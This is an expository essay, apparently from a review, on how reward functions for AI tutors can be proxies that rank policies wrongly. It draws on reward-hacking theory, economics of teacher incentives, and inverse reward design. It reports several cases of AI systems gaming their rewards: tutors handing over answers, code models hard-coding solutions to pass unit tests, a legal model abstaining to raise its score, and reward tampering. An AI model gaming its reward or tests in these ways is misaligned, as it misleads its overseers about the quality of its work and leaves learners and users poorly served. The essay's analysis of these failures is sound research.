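Many trials find that weaker students benefit most. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) describes two studies of children using a mathematics tutor with a story. In both, children who scored 0 to 2 out of 8 on the first test tended to improve more with the tutor than in the control condition. In the second study, the difference was significant only before correction for multiple comparisons, and the average gain of 2.29 points was based on seven children. The control group also started with slightly higher scores, which left it less room to improve.

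The pattern is plausible, since students who know little have more to learn and may depend more on good teaching. Four experiments in the 2019 review also found it. But researchers often look at subgroups after finding no overall difference, and with enough subgroups, one will probably show a benefit by chance. A trial designed to test weaker students, with the subgroup and the main outcome chosen in advance, would be much better evidence.

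### Practice with help and tests without it

Experiments with ordinary AI assistants provide direct evidence that students' success with help can be a bad measure of their learning. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee et al., 2026) summarises several. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), students with an assistant did better in practice but worse once they lost access to it. A reward for success during practice would have favoured the assistant. In other experiments, beginners with a code generator wrote more working programs but did not learn more.

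Withholding answers isn't enough to produce learning either. In one of the studies that Hou and colleagues cite, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that could not write code both raised task scores, but neither increased knowledge gains. In another, students rated a Socratic tutor as less helpful than direct help, and it produced no compensating gain in learning. A tutor rewarded for asking Socratic questions or withholding answers may therefore teach as intended without improving students' learning.

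*Access Timing as Scaffolding* tested a policy whose reward included theories of learning. The policy, trained by reinforcement learning, decided when 105 university students could use generative AI during a reading task. Its students did better on the later test and judged their own performance more accurately than students with unrestricted access. The researchers had also predicted that they would score higher than students with no AI, but the advantages they report over that group are fewer errors and less time during the task, both from exploratory comparisons.

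The trial supports limiting access, but it doesn't isolate the value of the learned timing. A fixed rule, such as ten minutes of independent work before any AI access, might have done as well. Researchers could check by adding a group in which each student gets the access times that the program chose for someone else. Both groups would then get the same amount of access, but only the original group would get it at times chosen for each student.

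These trials tested policies that choose exercises or control access, not language models trained to tutor in conversation. The evidence above for TutorRL, UCO, EDUARDO and PEARL comes from simulated students, judge models and teachers' ratings. None of it measures what human students learned from those tutors, so it is unknown whether their rewards improve human learning.

### What people do when a tutor asks a question

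Hou and colleagues' experiment shows how differently people can behave from those simulated students. They gave 131 adults three Python tasks, each with a different tutor based on the same language model. The first tutor answered and built whatever the learner requested. The second asked questions and gave way only when a learner gave up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds. The third, called CoMeT, gave more specific help each time a learner failed to use the last hint, and returned to the lightest help once the learner made progress. CoMeT followed written instructions rather than learning from a reward.

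The human learners often didn't answer CoMeT's questions, whereas a simulated student normally replies to every message. Their next message resolved the difficulty 37.0% of the time after CoMeT's first question about a decision, but only 21.8% of the time after the third. Of the 515 occasions when CoMeT reduced its help, 282 followed an answer to its question. Before the other 233, the learner had usually pasted in a plan or program, and had sometimes just written that everything was fine or asked the tutor to do the work.

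A full explanation from the learner was no better than a pasted plan or program as a sign that CoMeT could safely reduce its help. CoMeT later had to settle 30.3% of the decisions that were still open after an explanation, compared with 25.9% after a pasted plan or program. The figure was 40.3% when the learner's message was off target and 28.8% when it was about the right decision. The off-target group contained only 72 open decisions, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Still, a judge that rewards long, thoughtful replies could easily miss the more useful signal of whether the learner is working on the right problem.

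People also get frustrated, and a tutor that only asks questions can drive them to give up.

| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions with signs of distress | 0.8% | 16.0% | 8.4% |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave up the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |

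CoMeT gave the full answer least often but wrote the most code, because it supplied the work in pieces after discussing the decisions behind them. The experiment didn't test learning, so it is unknown whether this helped anyone learn. The table covers only people who finished all three tasks. Another 31 people started but didn't qualify, most because they completed no task, so the figures may understate how often tutors frustrate people.

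Leaving this behaviour out of a simulator can change which policy appears best. Suppose a tutor that only asks questions produces a gain of 0.4 when the student engages and nothing otherwise, while a tutor that adjusts its help produces 0.3 for everyone. If the simulated student always engages, training favours the first tutor. If only 60% of real students engage, that tutor's average gain is 0.24, which is lower than the second tutor's. A designer could make the simulated student ignore questions, ask for the answer or leave at rates measured in people. Those people would have to be similar to the students the tutor will teach, because paid adults working on short programming tasks may be more patient than children doing homework.

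## What tutoring rewards show about proxy objectives in general

Most of the failures described so far have the same form: the reward function gave a higher score to the tutor that taught worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

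Here J₁ is the expected total of the proxy reward, and J₂ is the expected total of the reward the designer cares about. Switching from π to π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, which means training can't raise J₁ at the expense of J₂.

Two kinds of proxy pass this test. A constant reward never ranks one policy above another, so it can't rank them wrongly, but it gives the tutor nothing to learn from. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is also safe, but the designer has to know the goal precisely to write one. Rescaling the true reward or adding a potential-based shaping term produces such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that only these two kinds pass if the tutor can choose its actions with any probabilities.

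### A test that covers two skills out of three

Suppose a tutor can teach fractions, decimals and percentages, and each skill is worth 1 point to the designer. This example adapts one from Skalse and colleagues about a robot cleaning three rooms.

| Tutor | Real value | Test of fractions | Test of fractions and decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches only fractions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teaches decimals and percentages | 2 | 0 | 1 |
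| Teaches fractions half the time, nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teaches fractions 40% of the time, percentages always | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The test of fractions is hackable, because the first tutor beats the second on the test but is worth less. The test of two skills is safe as long as the tutor either always or never teaches each skill, because a tutor that leads on that test leads by at least 1 point, and the untested skill can offset at most 1 point. The test is no longer safe once the tutor can teach a skill some of the time. The third tutor beats the fourth on the test by 0.1, although the fourth is worth almost three times as much.

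Restricting the set of policies helps only in some cases. Skalse and colleagues show that if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, an unhackable proxy must still be constant or equivalent to the goal, because both sets allow small changes of probability in every direction. If the set is finite, other unhackable proxies almost always exist.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in that last result. Suppose three tutors make a single decision and differ only in how often they give a hint: 20%, 50% or 80% of the time. Any reward then rises steadily with the hint rate, falls steadily or stays flat, so a proxy that isn't constant either matches the goal's ranking or reverses it. Outside such cases the result holds, but it guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. Finding one still requires knowing something about the true ranking.

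A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations, so it can't vary all its probabilities independently, and the impossibility theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The proxy can still fail, because one pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough, and the example needs only a tutor that can vary two habits.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversal even if the difference is tiny or if training would never come near either policy. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies but doesn't show how often they will fail.

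### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what designers usually worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model trained on example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

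This fits tutoring well. Under ordinary teaching, students who answer correctly straight after a lesson have probably learned more than those who don't, so immediate success is a reasonable proxy. The correlation breaks down when a tutor raises success by dictating answers. But it is unclear whether the TutorRL tutor trained without a penalty was hacking its reward in this sense, because nobody has measured whether its students learned less than the untrained tutor's students.

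Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and with a correlation of r between them,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × D)],

where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training improves the proxy by 1. If D is 1.44, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.35. If D is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the policy may have become worse.

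Most training of language models includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but the penalty compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this comparison can miss gradual drift. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a tutor could give a slightly bigger hint at every turn and leave the student having done nothing alone after twenty turns.

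They compared the two kinds of penalty in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues used. The table shows the true reward, where less negative is better.

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

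Both penalties prevented the collapse, apart from a slight loss with the action penalty in insulin dosing. Only the second clearly improved on the base policy in all three. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because they use the penalty weight that worked best on the true reward, which a designer normally can't observe.

Staying close to the base policy also protects only the good behavior that policy already had. By EDUARDO's standard, the model that TutorRL started from nearly always gave away the solution, so a tutor could easily improve on it and still teach badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards aren't hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, but that guarantee likewise depends on how good the reference policy is.

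Another option is to optimise the proxy less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a family of policies in which a single parameter sets how strongly the proxy is optimised. Under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as this parameter increases. A designer could therefore increase it until an independent measure stops improving. Training a tutor involves many parameters, however, and TutorRL's results rose and fell irregularly with the penalty weight, so a single drop doesn't prove that the best setting has been passed.

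### Reversals caused by the simulated student

A wrong student model can reverse the ranking of two policies, just as a wrong reward can. In the earlier example, teaching a new word was better for a simulated student who never forgets, but reviewing an old one was better for one who forgets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a pair of models exploitable. If the tutor can use any mix of actions, an imperfect student model must rank every policy correctly, rank them all equal, or reverse the order of at least one pair. For student models, limiting the tutor to a short list of policies does not generally guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

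The paper also limits how large a reversal can be. Let each turn earn between 0 and 1, let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective number of turns, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulated student assigns to the wrong replies in any situation. Rearranging the paper's bound, two policies can't differ in opposite directions under the two models by more than

H(H − 1) / (1/δ + H − 1).

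With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 turns and the total reward is at most 10. The bound is 0.83 for δ = 0.01 and 4.7, nearly half the maximum, for δ = 0.1. Language models that correct themselves after almost any feedback probably differ from real students by more than 0.1 in some situations, so the bound gives a tutor's designer little reassurance. It also shows why longer lessons need a more accurate simulated student.

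### Teachers paid by test scores

Economists studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of teachers paid according to their students' test scores. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and things such as curiosity and clear writing, which it doesn't. A bonus for test scores makes an hour spent on basic skills worth more to the teacher. If both kinds of work compete for the same hours, the teacher shifts some time from the unmeasured work to basic skills.

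If the test measures basic skills without error, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

B₁ − k × B₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tested and untested skills, and k is the untested effort that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of tested effort. If both values are 1 and k is 0.4, the best bonus is 0.6. If untested skills are worth 2 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfect and basic skills are valuable. If teaching one kind of skill makes it easier to teach the other, k is negative, and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

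Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best when the unmeasured work is essential. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which has no counterpart in a language-model tutor. Under a constant reward, the tutor keeps its old habits, which often include answering the question for the student. Tasks still compete, but for the limited number of turns in a dialogue rather than for effort, so moves that earn reward crowd out those that don't.

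People also find the crude exploits. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied teacher incentives in a randomised trial in Kenya. For two years, teachers of grades 4 to 8 in 50 of 100 primary schools could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, depending on their school's average score in district exams. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, the formula gave very low scores to enrolled pupils who missed the exam.

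| Outcome in the second year | Difference from the other 50 schools |
|---|---|
| Score on the reward formula | +0.215 standard deviations |
| Pupils taking the rewarded exam | +7.0 percentage points |
| Score on the rewarded exam | +0.136 standard deviations |
| Score on a separate exam without prizes | −0.017 standard deviations |
| Dropout rate | −0.8 percentage points, not significant |

About 64% of the rise in the formula score came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but schools held more exam preparation sessions. The score rose more in the second year than in the first (0.215 against 0.131), after teachers had seen how the prizes worked. A year after the prizes ended, the gain was 0.026.

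The trial is good evidence that teachers responded to the formula, and fairly good evidence that they responded narrowly. The second conclusion is weaker because the difference between the two exams was not statistically significant, and the rewarded exam was mostly multiple choice while the separate one was mostly fill-in-the-blank. The trial also showed no clear sign that untested learning fell. The results are therefore stronger evidence that new effort goes to what is measured than that this effort comes at the expense of everything else.

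### Reading the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, changes how the agent uses the formula. The agent assumes that the designer chose a written reward that works well in the situations they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations).

β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. If two candidates differ only over something that never came up in the situations the designer considered, the written reward provides no evidence for one over the other.

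Suppose a designer rewards a tutor when its student solves a new problem, and tests this reward only with confident students. The tutor then meets a student who panics when pressed to explain their reasoning. The written reward is equally consistent with two things the designer might have intended.

| Tutor's action | If only success matters | If distress matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Press for a justification | 0.6 | −0.4 |
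| Offer a worked example first | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A tutor that optimizes the reward exactly as written presses the student. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent instead picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, which here is giving the worked example.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated robot whose designer had seen only dirt, grass and a target. In new maps, lava covered 5% of the ground. Robots using inverse reward design drove into the lava much less often than robots that optimized the reward as written. The problem was harder for every method when the reward relied on a classifier trained without examples of lava, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. An LLM judge that has graded only ordinary lessons could make the same kind of mistake when grading a lesson with an unusual student.

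The cautious rule also avoids unfamiliar situations that are good. A student who masters a topic in one minute is as unfamiliar as one who panics, and the tutor might hold both to the standard lesson. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the designer follow-up questions, and a tutor could ask a teacher. The method also needs a list of candidate goals that includes something close to the real one. If no candidate includes distress, even a cautious tutor will ignore it.

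Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, avoids the list by shrinking the reward wherever value estimates or human raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that used simulated raters and included small grid worlds. The method works only if the reward's errors are larger where there is disagreement. If judges are all too lenient about what counts as handing over the answer, they will agree with one another even though they are wrong.

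### Paying assistants for what users can later do alone

Macina and colleagues end their paper on EDUARDO by suggesting that rewarding what users can do on their own may carry over to any domain where an AI assistant should build the user's abilities. The remark is brief, and they tested the idea only in mathematics tutoring with simulated students.

The proposal addresses a real fault in training an assistant on immediate approval, which rewards supplying the answer regardless of whether the user could produce it next time. A reward based on a later, unaided test would have penalized the assistant in Bastani and colleagues' field experiment, because students did worse once they lost access to it.

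It would still be a proxy, and an assistant could raise it in several ways without helping anyone.

| Way to raise the reward | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| Steer users towards skills that improve quickly | Have the user or a teacher choose the skill beforehand |
| Take credit for progress users would have made anyway | Compare with randomly chosen users who got ordinary help |
| Coach users for the format of the test | Use tasks from the user's real work, in varied formats |
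| Drive away those who learn slowly | Count everyone who started |
| Make the user's starting level look low | Test before the first conversation |

A reward based on users' progress can credit an assistant for what they learned without its help. This is a serious problem even in simulation, where students improved with a nearly silent tutor. With people, the test may come months later, after they have read books, asked friends and used other assistants. An assistant would also need something like EDUARDO's gates, since the measured gain hardly changed when that tutor gave away more solutions.

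Often, though, the user is right to want the answer. Someone translating a menu doesn't need a language lesson, and someone asking about a possible poisoning needs instructions at once. For ordinary tasks, the choice depends partly on how often the user will repeat the task. If learning to do something takes 20 minutes longer than getting the answer and saves 5 minutes each time afterwards, the user recovers the extra time after four uses. An experienced programmer may prefer to always delegate routine scripts, and an assistant that keeps quizzing them is worse for them.

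The reward for independence therefore suits people who have chosen to learn. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it can help to put easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that strong incentives for one kind don't draw effort from the other. By the same reasoning, an assistant could have separate modes for teaching and for answering, each with its own reward. The user should choose the mode, because an assistant that could influence the choice would learn to steer people towards whichever mode gave it more reward.

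### How far the comparison with general AI systems goes

Designers can't directly observe whether a tutor's student has learned or whether a general assistant's advice was good for the user. In both cases the effects may appear long after training has assigned the reward, and a judge that reads only the transcript can be fooled.

Recent work on language models shows the same pattern outside education. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a reward for surface features of good answers. The reward did not penalize abstaining, so the highest-scoring policy was to avoid committing to an answer. On 84 held-out examples, the proxy score rose after training without any rise in correctness. The experiment is small, but its result closely resembles that of TutorRL's tutor trained only on the judges' penalty, which revealed little to its students, scored well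 for teaching quality and hardly helped them.

Language models trained on code can write trivial or hard-coded solutions that pass the unit tests without solving the general problem, according to research summarised in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). This is like a tutor giving the student the answer to the one question on the exam. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, cites findings that training too hard against a learned judge can lower human-judged quality. Retraining the judge in rounds reduces the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

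Tutoring differs from other uses of proxy objectives partly because researchers can test learning independently of the tutor. They can give students new problems a month later, without access to the tutor, so the tutor can affect the result only through what the students have learned. A coding model, by contrast, writes the code that the unit tests examine. Much of what general assistants do, such as giving career advice or judging research plans, has no equally direct test.

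Second, the people who evaluate a mathematics tutor know the mathematics, so they can check its claims against a reference solution, as EDUARDO's training environment checks the student's answers. The harder problem in alignment is evaluating systems whose work the evaluators can't fully follow.

Third, a tutor can usually only write messages. Skalse and colleagues count reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. A tutor that only talks to a student can't edit the file of the student's marks, whereas an agent with access to a computer might be able to.

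Tutoring is therefore an easier case than general alignment, yet designers have still struggled with it. Its main advantage is the outside test, but optimizing for that test can make it less reliable. The Kenyan exams became a worse measure of learning when prizes depended on them, and the same could happen to a delayed test if designers used it as the reward for thousands of tutor updates. Using the test only to choose between a few finished tutors carries much less of this risk.
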